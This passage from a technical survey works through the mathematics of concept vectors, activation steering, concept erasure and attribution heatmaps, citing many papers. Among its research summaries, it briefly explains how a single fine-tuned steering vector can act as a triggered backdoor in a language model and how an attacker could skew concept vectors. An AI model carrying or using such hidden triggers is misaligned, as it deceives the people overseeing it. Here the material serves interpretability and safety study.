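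This similarity is less surprising given that an SVM's direction is a weighted sum of training examples, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. Examples with nonzero weight are called support vectors. When there are far more entries than examples, most examples become support vectors. In the last layer before the output, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to nearly 100% of the random ones were support vectors. If all the weights were equal, the SVM's direction would be exactly δ. But even when most examples are support vectors, their weights are not all equal, so the two directions still differ.

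The SVM and FastCAV sometimes differ widely in accuracy. For one concept in one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM classified 95% of the test images correctly and FastCAV only 55%. The gap exceeded 25 percentage points for 2.8% of all vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in nearly two thirds of those cases. Where the SVM did better, the likely reason is that the class means were close together compared with the spread of the data.

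FastCAV's vectors were also more stable than the SVM's. Across 30 sets of random images, the average cosine between FastCAV vectors was 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for SVM vectors. Part of this advantage comes from the test keeping the concept images fixed. Every FastCAV vector for a concept therefore contained the same μ₁, and only the mean of the random images varied. The test did not measure stability when the concept images change.

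FastCAV was fast enough for Schmalwasser and colleagues to train an image network from scratch and compute vectors for many textures after every epoch, using 100 random sets each time. They found, for example, that "wave" was the texture the first block of the network learned best but ranked only 32nd in the last block. An ordinary mean difference would have made the same study possible. They compared FastCAV with the SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and the Fisher discriminant, but not with Pattern-CAV or the mean difference, which would have tied with FastCAV on accuracy.

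### How researchers noticed, and what followed

Zaigrajew and colleagues discovered the overlap by accident, when FastCAV, Pattern-CAV and the mean difference produced similar results on every metric in preliminary runs of their benchmark. They compared the vectors next, then the formulas. They cited a proof by Pahde and colleagues for Pattern-CAV and derived the FastCAV case themselves for classes of equal size. In their published table for one image model, the three methods' rows match to the last printed digit, including the error bars.

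Another method in the same benchmark comes close to being a fourth copy. It encodes each activation as a vector z of sparse autoencoder features, takes the mean difference of the features, and multiplies the result by the decoder matrix W. The autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation is Wz, so by linearity

W(z̄₁ − z̄₀) = (average reconstruction with the concept) − (average reconstruction without it)

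where z̄₁ and z̄₀ are the average feature vectors of the two classes. This is δ minus the mean difference of the reconstruction errors. If the errors are small, or unrelated to the concept, the autoencoder adds almost nothing to this particular vector. Its detection score on the face photographs was the same as the mean difference's, 0.83.

The identity also makes some weaknesses of TCAV easier to analyse, because the sensitivity becomes gᵀδ = gᵀμ₁ − gᵀμ₀. The second term depends on images that don't show the concept. If a researcher replaces random photographs with noise, μ₀ changes, and δ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, even though the concept images are the same. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) call the choice of non-concept examples rather arbitrary and show how an attacker could exploit it to alter a concept vector, so that the sensitivities of several image classes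 shift towards signs chosen in advance.

The 2026 paper by Schnoor and colleagues deals with the sign in the last step of TCAV. More examples make the vector more accurate, but they don't always make the sign more reliable. Suppose the estimate of gᵀδ is roughly Gaussian, with a true value m and a standard deviation of s/√N for N examples. The probability that it is positive is Φ(m√N/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If m is a tenth of s, this probability is 69% with 25 examples, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. If the concept has no influence, m is zero and the probability is 50% for any N.

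The usual remedy, which Kim and colleagues also proposed, is to split the examples into groups, compute a vector for each group and average the TCAV scores. If the groups have the same size and the same proportion of each class, the average of their mean-difference vectors equals the mean difference for all the data. Splitting therefore can't improve the vector, and each group's score relies on a noisier estimate of it. Schnoor and colleagues instead compute a single vector. They replace the yes-or-no test of whether each sensitivity gᵀv is positive with Φ(αgᵀv), which is close to ½ when the sensitivity is close to zero. Under a Gaussian model, they derive a value of α that gives the same average score as splitting, with no more variance.

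In this smoothed version, the length of v matters. FastCAV and Pattern-CAV always give the same ordinary TCAV score, but with balanced classes FastCAV needs an α twice as large to give the same smoothed score, unless the researcher normalises both vectors first.

### Steering methods for language models

Im and Li write the main methods for steering language models in a common notation, which makes their overlap easy to see. Each method starts from contrast pairs. For pair i, dᵢ is the activation on the desired text minus the activation on the undesired text at the same layer.

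Activation Addition (ActAdd), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, can use a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Its vector is d₁, a mean difference computed from one example per class. The vector contains every difference between the two prompts, including tone, topic and word frequency.

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), from Rimsky and colleagues, averages activation differences over many pairs of prompts, so its vector is δ by definition. In the multiple-choice version, the prompts in each pair share a question but end in different answer letters, one for the desired behaviour and one for its opposite. Averaging over N independent pairs divides the variance of incidental differences by N, but it can't remove differences that occur in every pair. If the desired answer were always A, for example, δ would partly be a direction for the letter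 A.

Representation engineering, from Zou and colleagues, takes the first principal component of the differences. As the previous section showed, this component is close to δ if the differences are mostly the same and the analysis doesn't subtract their mean. Zaigrajew and colleagues use a variant that first scales every difference to length 1, so that a few very large differences don't dominate the result. When face photographs were paired at random, this variant detected concepts only slightly better than chance.

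Inference-time intervention (ITI), from Li and colleagues, trains a linear classifier on the two sets of activations and steers along its weights, scaling the vector to the standard deviation of the activations in that direction. Im and Li tested this classifier version. Li and colleagues also tried the mean difference, which they called "mass mean shift", and it steered better than the classifier's weights. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite the ITI paper as one of the origins of the mean-difference method. Results reported for "ITI" could therefore come from either vector.

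### Which steering vector is best?

Im and Li answer this question with the theorem from the previous section, that δ is the fixed shift with the smallest average squared error. For any vector v, the average squared distance between a shifted undesired activation and its desired partner splits into two parts:

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − δ‖² + ‖v − δ‖²

The cross term vanishes because d − δ averages to zero. The first part doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = δ, so δ is the optimum. Pairing the examples differently doesn't change the optimum, since the average of d is μ₁ − μ₀ for any pairing. Better pairs reduce the remaining error and make the estimate of δ more precise.

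The formula also gives the excess error of other vectors. A vector in the same direction as δ but half as long has an excess error of ¼‖δ‖². Not steering at all has an excess error of ‖δ‖², and steering with a vector v orthogonal to δ increases this to ‖δ‖² + ‖v‖². By this measure, steering along a principal component orthogonal to δ is worse than not steering.

The theorem covers only fixed vectors, so a method that adapts its edit to each activation can do better. It also measures distance between activations rather than changes in behaviour, and a small shift in one direction may change behaviour more than a large shift in another. Nora Belrose's theorems on worst-case effects support δ without relying on distance, but they guarantee only the sign of the effect.

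The objective also covers only undesired activations. Adding δ to an activation that already shows the desired behaviour moves it to around μ₁ + δ, past the desired group by the full distance between the two groups. This probably explains part of the drop in performance that Im and Li observed when they steered a model on questions it already answered in the desired way. The average probability of the desired answer fell by 53 percentage points for survival instinct and 44 for corrigibility, but only 7 for a test about a decision puzzle.

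In the previous section, the mean difference did best on average at steering the model towards each behaviour. Im and Li also subtracted the vectors to make each behaviour less common. Averaged over the seven multiple-choice tests, the model then chose the answer showing the behaviour 18% of the time with the mean difference, 28% with the classifier's vector, 41% with the principal component of the differences and 45% with the principal component of all the activations. The mean difference had the largest effect for every behaviour.

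These experiments don't fully separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length. Im and Li searched over multipliers from 0.5 to 3, but they scaled the principal components to length 1 and left δ at its natural length. A principal component could therefore move an activation by at most 3 units. If δ was much longer than that, part of its advantage came from moving activations farther. The principal component's direction was clearly a problem too, at least for corrigibility. When Im and Li plotted the activations along the principal component of the differences, the desired and undesired examples overlapped, and the direction that separated them was almost perpendicular to that component.

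The results for open-ended answers are also evidence against a simple ranking, since the classifier's vector had the largest effect on three of the seven behaviours. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding a vector with the ratings after subtracting it. For corrigibility, the gap was 7.6 points with the classifier's vector and 2.3 with the mean difference. For wealth seeking, it was 2.5 and 0.4. A vector can therefore be optimal in squared distance and still affect what the model writes much less than another vector does.

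### Two general routes to a mean shift

Two broader theories also lead to δ. They start from different goals and make different assumptions about covariance.

One goal is to move each activation towards places where desired activations are common and undesired ones are rare. If p₁ and p₀ are the two densities, this means following the gradient of log p₁(h) − log p₀(h). Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, argue that many existing steering methods pursue this objective implicitly. For a Gaussian with mean μ and identity covariance, the log density is −½‖h − μ‖² plus a constant, and its gradient is μ − h. The difference between the two gradients is

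(μ₁ − h) − (μ₀ − h) = μ₁ − μ₀ = δ

The activation h cancels, so the direction is the same everywhere and a fixed steering vector loses nothing.

The other goal comes from optimal transport, which looks for the map T that turns the undesired distribution into the desired one with the least average squared movement. For any such map, the average displacement must be δ, because the map has to carry one mean to the other. The cost is therefore

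E‖T(h) − h‖² = ‖δ‖² + (total variance of the displacement)

Only the variance of the displacement can differ between maps, and it is zero if every activation moves by the same vector. When the two Gaussians have equal covariance, adding δ turns one exactly into the other, so it is the map with the smallest mean squared displacement. The same argument holds for any two distributions that differ only by a shift.

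The two theories disagree when the shared covariance Σ is not a multiple of the identity. The density ratio then gives the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹δ, the direction in which the evidence for the concept grows fastest. Transport still gives δ, the shift that turns typical undesired activations into typical desired ones. In the example of the previous section, where δ was (2, 0) and the entries had a correlation of 0.8, the two directions are 39 degrees apart.

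If the covariances of the undesired and desired activations (Σ₀ and Σ₁) differ, no single vector satisfies either theory. The table shows all three cases.

| Covariances | Gradient of the log density ratio | Optimal transport displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both the identity | δ | δ |
| Equal to Σ | Σ⁻¹δ | δ |
| Σ₀ and Σ₁ differ | Σ₀⁻¹(h − μ₀) − Σ₁⁻¹(h − μ₁) | δ + (A − I)(h − μ₀) |

The matrix A stretches the undesired distribution into the shape of the desired one:

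A = Σ₀^(−1/2)(Σ₀^(1/2)Σ₁Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₀^(−1/2)

Suppose δ is again (2, 0), but the two entries of the activations are uncorrelated. Both entries have variance 1 in the undesired class, but the second has variance 4 in the desired class. For an undesired activation whose second entry is one unit above the mean, the density ratio gives (2, 0.75) and transport gives (2, 1). If the second entry is one unit below the mean, they give (2, −0.75) and (2, −1). Both methods move the second entry away from its mean because it varies more in the desired class. Averaged over the undesired class, both vectors equal δ in this example. Adding δ alone gives the correct mean but leaves the variance of the second entry at 1 instead of 4.

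A fixed vector can also emerge without any assumption about the shape of the data, if the method estimates the densities coarsely. A common estimate places a Gaussian bump of width √b on every example and adds up the bumps. The gradient of the log density ratio, multiplied by b, is then

(weighted mean of desired examples) − (weighted mean of undesired examples)

where examples near h get more weight. With very wide bumps, all the weights are equal and the result is δ for every h. With very narrow ones, it is the nearest desired example minus the nearest undesired one. The width determines how far the method departs from a mean difference.

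Dalili and colleagues use an elaborate version of this formula. They found that activations at a given layer have nearly the same length (the standard deviation is 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean across four language models), so they treat the activations as points on a sphere. They then find the most likely random paths from the undesired points to the desired ones, which is called the Schrödinger bridge problem. The solution gives the examples extra weights, and the steering direction is the weighted average of the directions towards desired examples minus the weighted average of the directions towards undesired ones.

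Dalili and colleagues' formula implies that all the weights become equal when both the bumps and the paths are very spread out. If the activations are also at small angles to one another, the steering direction is approximately δ, computed from activations scaled to length 1, minus the part of δ that would change the length of the activation. Dalili and colleagues choose the widths to suit each activation, so their method doesn't normally operate in this limit. It still uses δ to set the strength of the edit, which decreases as the activation's cosine with δ increases.

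### When fine-tuning acts like a constant vector

A steering vector leaves the model's weights alone, whereas fine-tuning changes them and could in principle alter each activation differently. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. For an input x to that layer, the change in the output is BAx. If x̄ is the average input, this change is

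BAx = BAx̄ + BA(x − x̄)

The first term is a constant vector, so if the second term is small for most inputs, the adapter does almost the same thing as a steering vector.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that in many published examples of out-of-context reasoning, the fine-tuned adapter essentially adds a constant vector for a general concept. Out-of-context reasoning is when a model draws broad conclusions from fine-tuning data that never state them. For example, a model trained only to choose the riskier of two options may later describe itself as a risk-taker. The added vector helps with the training task and also affects the model's behaviour wherever the concept is relevant, which looks like surprisingly deep generalisation.

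As further evidence, they trained steering vectors from scratch on the same tasks, without an adapter, and these also produced out-of-context reasoning. Adding one trained vector to every prompt was also enough for a backdoor, where the model should change its behaviour only if the prompt contains a trigger. This is possible because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a behaviour starts when some internal score exceeds 1.5, and the trigger and the vector each contribute 1. The vector alone is not enough, so the behaviour starts only when the prompt also contains the trigger.

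The constant vector is also a mean difference in one sense. If the adapter is in a single layer, BAx̄ is that layer's average output after fine-tuning minus its average output before, on the same inputs. It is also the best constant approximation to the adapter, by the same squared-error argument that Im and Li use. But this is a difference between two models, not between examples with and without a concept. The vector results from training to lower the loss, and it may not point in the same direction as the δ that a researcher would compute from risky and cautious texts.

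A single vector can reproduce the generalisation, but this doesn't explain how the rest of the model turns the vector into behaviour, or show that all fine-tuning works this way. A constant shift is the same for every input, so a task with many unrelated associations, such as a different code word for each of a thousand cities, probably needs the part of the adapter that varies with the input.

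## Does removing a concept take more than one projection?

A single projection that removes the mean difference δ hides a yes-or-no concept from any linear probe that minimises a convex loss. Removing a classifier's weights instead usually takes many rounds. Nonlinear classifiers can still detect the concept after either edit, and on some data even a linear rule can.

Concept erasure has two main uses. One is fairness, such as keeping a classifier that screens job applicants from using gender. The other is testing what a model relies on, by removing a concept and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If the edit also damages other information, that damage could have caused the change, so researchers want to remove as little as possible.

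Activations are linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the concept from them better than a constant guess does. Some papers define "better" as higher accuracy and others as lower loss, and the two definitions can give different answers.

### Projecting out one classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has three steps:

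1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Scale its weight vector w to length 1 and project it out of every activation, replacing h with h − (wᵀh)w. The classifier now gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until accuracy is close to chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues thought one projection was not enough because several directions can each partly predict a concept, so a new classifier can often still beat chance after the first projection. Their experiments seemed to confirm this. They used GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, and took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the line between "she" and "he", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear SVM separated male from female words with 100% accuracy, as expected, because the labels came from a linear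 score. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of projection and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked vectors instead, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

Another explanation is that each round removes the wrong direction. A probe's weights usually tilt away from δ, and projecting them out leaves a mean difference of length

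‖δ‖ sin θ

where θ is the angle between w and δ. In the two-entry example from earlier sections, δ is (2, 0), the within-class correlation is 0.8, and the ideal probe lies 39 degrees from δ. Projecting out the probe leaves a mean difference of length 1.25, and a new classifier still reaches 68% accuracy. Projecting out δ leaves only the second entry, which has the same distribution in both classes, so accuracy falls to 50% at once. If every round's classifier were 60 degrees from the remaining mean difference, ten rounds would still leave 24% of its original length. The number of INLP rounds is therefore poor evidence of how many directions a concept occupies.

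Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, reached a similar conclusion with RLACE, a minimax game in which one player chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss and the other chooses a projection to maximise it. For least-squares regression, the exact solution is to project out the covariance between the activations and the label. With centred activations and yes-or-no labels, this covariance is δ up to scale, so the regression version of RLACE removes exactly the mean difference. For logistic regression they found no closed form, and RLACE alternates between improving the predictor and the projection.

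"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" tested the logistic version on BERT activations from short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Removing one direction with RLACE reduced accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, and accuracy at predicting profession only from 79.1% to 78.9%. One round of INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0%. A hundred rounds reduced it to 53.2% but also lowered profession accuracy to 71.9%.

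### Removing only the mean difference

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed Mean Projection, which needs no game and no training. It computes δ from every example, scales it to length 1 and projects it out. They point out that the SVM in INLP instead chooses its direction from examples near the boundary between the classes, so the bulk of each class can remain shifted after the projection.

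They repeated the GloVe experiments with the same words. In the table, the first two rows show the accuracies of linear classifiers, and the last four rows show INLP results for 35 rounds.

| Measure | Original vectors | INLP | Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, male or female | 100% | 50.5% after 14 rounds | 50.6% |
| Accuracy, male, female or neutral | 100% | 34.9% after 12 rounds | 34.2% |
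| Accuracy of a small nonlinear network | not reported | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Changed neighbours of 40 random words | – | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Changed neighbours of 22 given names | – | 56 of 66 | 24 of 66 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |

With three classes, Mean Projection removes two directions, because it takes two differences to connect three means.

In the last row, INLP's vectors agreed better with human judgements of which words are similar, but most of that improvement came from having fewer dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that removing gender might be responsible. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by applying Mean Projection once and then removing 34 random directions. This raised the correlation with human judgements to 0.478 on average over 500 runs, and INLP's 0.489 was within the 95% range. Even 35 random projections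 with no targeted step raised it to 0.447. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses INLP to test what a model relies on, because most of INLP's rounds may change the vectors in ways unrelated to the concept.

The results of the biography experiments were more mixed. With BERT activations, profession accuracy was slightly higher after Mean Projection (75.2%) than after INLP (74.7%), but INLP reduced the gap between men and women in correctly recognised professions by 64%, compared with 52% for Mean Projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate mean difference for each of 28 professions, so this experiment did not test a single projection.

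### Why equal means are enough

Mean Projection worked on these word vectors, and Nora Belrose and colleagues explain why in *LEACE*. For a yes-or-no concept, their theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, whatever the convex loss.
- The two classes have the same mean activation.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

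The proof that equal class means suffice uses the Jensen step from Belrose's theorem about admissible predictors. Replacing each example's score with the average score of its class can't increase a convex loss. If the class means are equal, the two average scores are also equal, so the replacement is a constant prediction that does at least as well as the original predictor. This argument doesn't require a monotonic loss, so it also covers squared error.

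For the converse, suppose δ isn't zero. Then some entry of the activation has nonzero covariance with the label, so a least-squares probe can use that entry to get a lower squared error than any constant. Squared error is convex, so the first condition fails.

Projecting out δ makes the two means equal, so Mean Projection meets the condition exactly. For a concept with k classes, all k means must be equal, which requires removing at most k − 1 directions. INLP can remove many more. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from a language model, INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE.

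### Finding the smallest edit

Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least in average squared distance, among all edits of the form Ah + b. Its formula is

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the data, and P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened mean difference, Σ^(−1/2)δ. Read from right to left, the LEACE formula centres and whitens the activation, projects it onto the whitened mean difference, converts the result back to the original units and subtracts it from the activation.

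For two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Mean Projection, if it also leaves the overall mean in place, is

r(h) = h − δ · δᵀ(h − μ) / (δᵀδ)

Mean Projection and LEACE both move every activation along δ, but Mean Projection calculates how far using δ itself, while LEACE uses the least-squares probe, Σ⁻¹δ.

Whitening gives the smallest edit that makes the means equal. If the subtracted part is M(h − μ), the means become equal only if Mδ = δ, which fixes the product of each row m of M with δ. The average squared change is the sum of mᵀΣm over the rows, and in whitened coordinates each term is the squared length of its row. The shortest row with the required product points along the whitened mean difference, and using that direction for every row gives the LEACE formula.

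In the two-entry example, if the overall mean is zero, Mean Projection sets the first entry to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the first entry with 0.8 times the second, which reduces the average squared change to 1.36. This doesn't separate the class means again, because the second entry has the same mean in both classes. LEACE therefore keeps the part of the first entry that can be predicted from the second. The two methods are the same if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, which is always true after whitening.

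The guarantee applies to the data used to compute the means and the covariance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that after LEACE, a fully trained logistic probe must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those data. That result is therefore not evidence that the edit works on new data.

### Equal means can leave accuracy above chance

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also show that Mean Projection can guard a concept poorly. Their result is consistent with the theorem because they count misclassified examples, while the theorem is about convex losses.

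Moving the outliers in the earlier counterexample from −100 to −9 shows the difference. All examples without the concept are at 0, while 90% of the examples with it are at 1 and the other 10% are at −9. Both means are now zero, so the activations satisfy the theorem's condition. Yet the rule "present if above 0.5" is still right for 95% of a balanced dataset, and the entry has an AUROC of 0.90.

A logistic predictor with the score h − 0.5 makes the same decisions. Its average log loss is 0.93, compared with 0.69 for always predicting a probability of one half. The outliers are 5% of the data, but each has a loss of 9.5 because the predictor gives its true class a probability near zero. In the accuracy calculation, each outlier is one mistake, however far away it is. Making the outliers rarer and farther away can bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, but never to 100%, because classes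 that a linear rule separates perfectly have different means.

An auditor could easily miss this kind of leak, because a logistic probe trained to convergence on these data would have a weight of zero and the concept would seem to be gone. The same applies to a regularised SVM, whose hinge loss is also convex. The near-chance SVM accuracy on the GloVe vectors therefore doesn't rule out a better linear rule, although nothing suggests that those vectors contain outliers this extreme.

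Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the two means with Tukey medians, which outliers affect much less. A Tukey median is a point chosen so that any flat cut through it leaves as many examples as possible on each side. If the smaller class has m examples with d entries each, even the best linear classifier must make at least m/(d + 1) mistakes after the projection. This guarantee is weak, but they prove that no single projection can guarantee much more. For some datasets, a linear classifier can get all but about m/d examples right no matter which direction is projected out. With 7,500 words per class and 300 entries, that would be 25 mistakes among 15,000 words. So one projection isn't always enough to remove a concept, if removal is measured by accuracy. The experiments used only the means, because Tukey medians take too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

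### Leaks within groups

A concept can also remain predictable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that INLP can hide gender across all the biographies but leave it predictable among nurses, so in the biography experiments they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the concept is associated with the task. Suppose an edit makes the average activation independent of the concept within each task group, leaving means m₁ and m₀ for the two groups. The mean difference for the concept over the whole dataset is then

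β(m₁ − m₀)

where β is the share of examples in the first task group among those with the concept, minus the share among those without it. If β isn't zero, the overall means can match only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear probe can predict the task either. An edit that preserves the linear task signal must therefore leave either an overall difference or a difference within at least one group.

The experiments covered 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, with four image models. For all four, the erased attribute was still detectable after LEACE among images with the same task label. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A test that ignored the diagnosis could have missed this, because an attacker who used only the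 erased embeddings did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

The proposed alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the mean difference within each task group, so a yes-or-no task can require removing two directions. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the task accuracy that LEACE had lost. Its leakage within groups stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so it mainly improved usefulness rather than privacy.

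### What nonlinear classifiers can recover

Two classes can have the same mean but different shapes, and a nonlinear classifier can use the difference to tell them apart. For example, if both classes are Gaussian with mean zero but have standard deviations of 1 and 3, guessing the second class whenever |h| is above 1.57 is right 74% of the time. In the GloVe experiments, a small neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after Mean Projection and more than 90% after RLACE. Even after 35 rounds of INLP, the network's accuracy was 85.0%, while an SVM with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance, so one nonlinear classifier's failure is weak evidence that a concept has been erased.

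More recent models have the same problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that both plain projection and LEACE can leave information about a concept in the covariance of an image model's activations, where a quadratic classifier can recover it.

A model can also recover the concept through an ordinary output layer. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the concept present in two opposite quadrants and absent in the other two. The class means can be equal, but a softmax classifier with four outputs can still identify the quadrant and therefore the concept. On BERT biographies guarded with RLACE, they found classifiers with four to eight outputs that recovered gender perfectly. This shows that such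 leakage is possible, but they trained these classifiers specifically to leak gender, so a typical profession classifier may not do the same. The result still matters for language models because their final layer is a softmax over thousands of tokens.

EleutherAI's *oracle leace* describes a variant of LEACE that uses the true labels during erasure, and warns that this can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose an entry contains only whole numbers, with a mean of 2.3 in one class and 2.6 in the other. Subtracting each class's own mean makes the means equal. But every value in the first class now ends in .7 or .3, depending on its sign, and every value in the second ends in .4 or .6, so the decimals identify the class perfectly.

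Some newer methods are designed to match the classes' whole distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection to make these distributions similar, and in some settings the accuracy of nonlinear probes fell almost to chance. The method worked less well on strong linear signals, so an improved version applies LEACE first. Stronger erasure also required removing more dimensions, a drawback that Mean Projection avoids.

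According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. The paper's method trains an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's value. If the code is independent, no classifier can recover the concept from it, but training may achieve that independence only approximately.

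## Which explanation heatmaps are a gradient multiplied by the input?

The ε form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input if the network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Several other methods give the same scores on linear models. Guided backpropagation, which produces some of the clearest heatmaps, partly reconstructs the input image. Researchers discovered most of this between 2016 and 2018, years before they found similar overlaps among concept vectors.

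All of these are attribution methods. Given an input x and an output score S(x), such as an image network's score for "cat", they assign each input feature a number for its contribution to the score. When the features are pixels, the numbers form a heatmap.

The simplest attribution is the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score S changes with feature xᵢ. Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ changes what it measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose $100,000 is invested in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, and the final capital is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient × input is ($105,000, $10,000), so most of the final capital came from the first.

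### Why LRP gives the same scores

LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, zⱼ is the total input to unit j, including its bias, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

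A small network with two ReLU units shows the steps:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), S = 3h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 3 and the score is 6. With ε = 0, LRP proceeds as follows:

1. The first unit contributed 12 to the score and the second −6, so these are their relevances.
2. Both inputs contributed 2 to h₁, so each gets half of 12, which is 6.
3. The inputs contributed 4 and −1 to h₂. The first gets 4/3 of −6, which is −8, and the second gets −1/3 of −6, which is 2.
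4. The totals are −2 for x₁ and 8 for x₂.

The gradient is (3 − 4, 6 + 2) = (−1, 8), and multiplying it by the input also gives −2 and 8.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain that LRP matches the gradient multiplied by the input because the hidden activations cancel. A hidden unit's relevance is proportional to its own activation, and LRP divides by that activation in the next step. This leaves the input multiplied by products of weights, which add up to the gradient when summed over the active paths. Ancona and colleagues prove the result for any number of layers. They also show that for another nonlinearity f, ε-LRP replaces the slope f′(z) in the chain rule with the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't.

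The identity requires a negligible ε. With ε = 1, the scores in the example are −1.0 and 5.4.

The network can have biases, as long as the denominators include them. If h₁ has a bias of 2, the output rises to 12, and the scores stay at −2 and 8 because the other 6 is assigned to the bias. Leaving the bias out of the denominator changes the scores to 1 and 11. These add up to the full output, but the first input's score has changed sign.

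With other nonlinearities, the slope and the ratio can differ greatly. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful heatmaps on sigmoid networks. For GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU used in many transformers, the slope at z = 1 is 1.08 and the ratio is 0.84. GELU can also output negative numbers, so *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) changes the LRP rule to pass relevance only through positive contributions. The identity doesn't cover that rule or other LRP variants that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

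### Methods that compare with a reference input

Gradient × input can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. If S(x) = min(x, 1) and x = 2, the gradient is zero, although the score would fall from 1 to 0 if x were set to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, often zero, to the actual input, and multiplying by the difference between them. With a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1.

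The two methods agree exactly on a ReLU network without biases if the reference is zero. Scaling the input to such a network by a positive number scales every unit by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off along the line from zero to the input, and the gradient is constant along it.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also uses a reference. It replaces each nonlinearity's slope with its average slope between the reference and the input. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT equals ε-LRP when the reference is zero, the network has no biases and its nonlinearities satisfy f(0) = 0. All four methods therefore give the same result on ReLU networks without biases, but most trained networks have biases.

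The difference can affect which parts of the input are highlighted. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained two particular short patterns. In the sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores, while gradient × input missed one.

### Shapley values on a linear model

SHAP, another popular method, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines this value using v(A), the average output when the features in a set A keep their actual values and the others vary. A feature's Shapley value is the weighted average change in v when the feature is added to A, taken over all sets A that don't already contain it.

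For a linear model with weights w and independent features with means μ, this is

v(A) = b + Σ(i in A) wᵢxᵢ + Σ(i not in A) wᵢμᵢ

Adding feature i replaces wᵢμᵢ with wᵢxᵢ, whatever else is in the set. The change is always the same, and the averaging weights sum to 1, so the Shapley value is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

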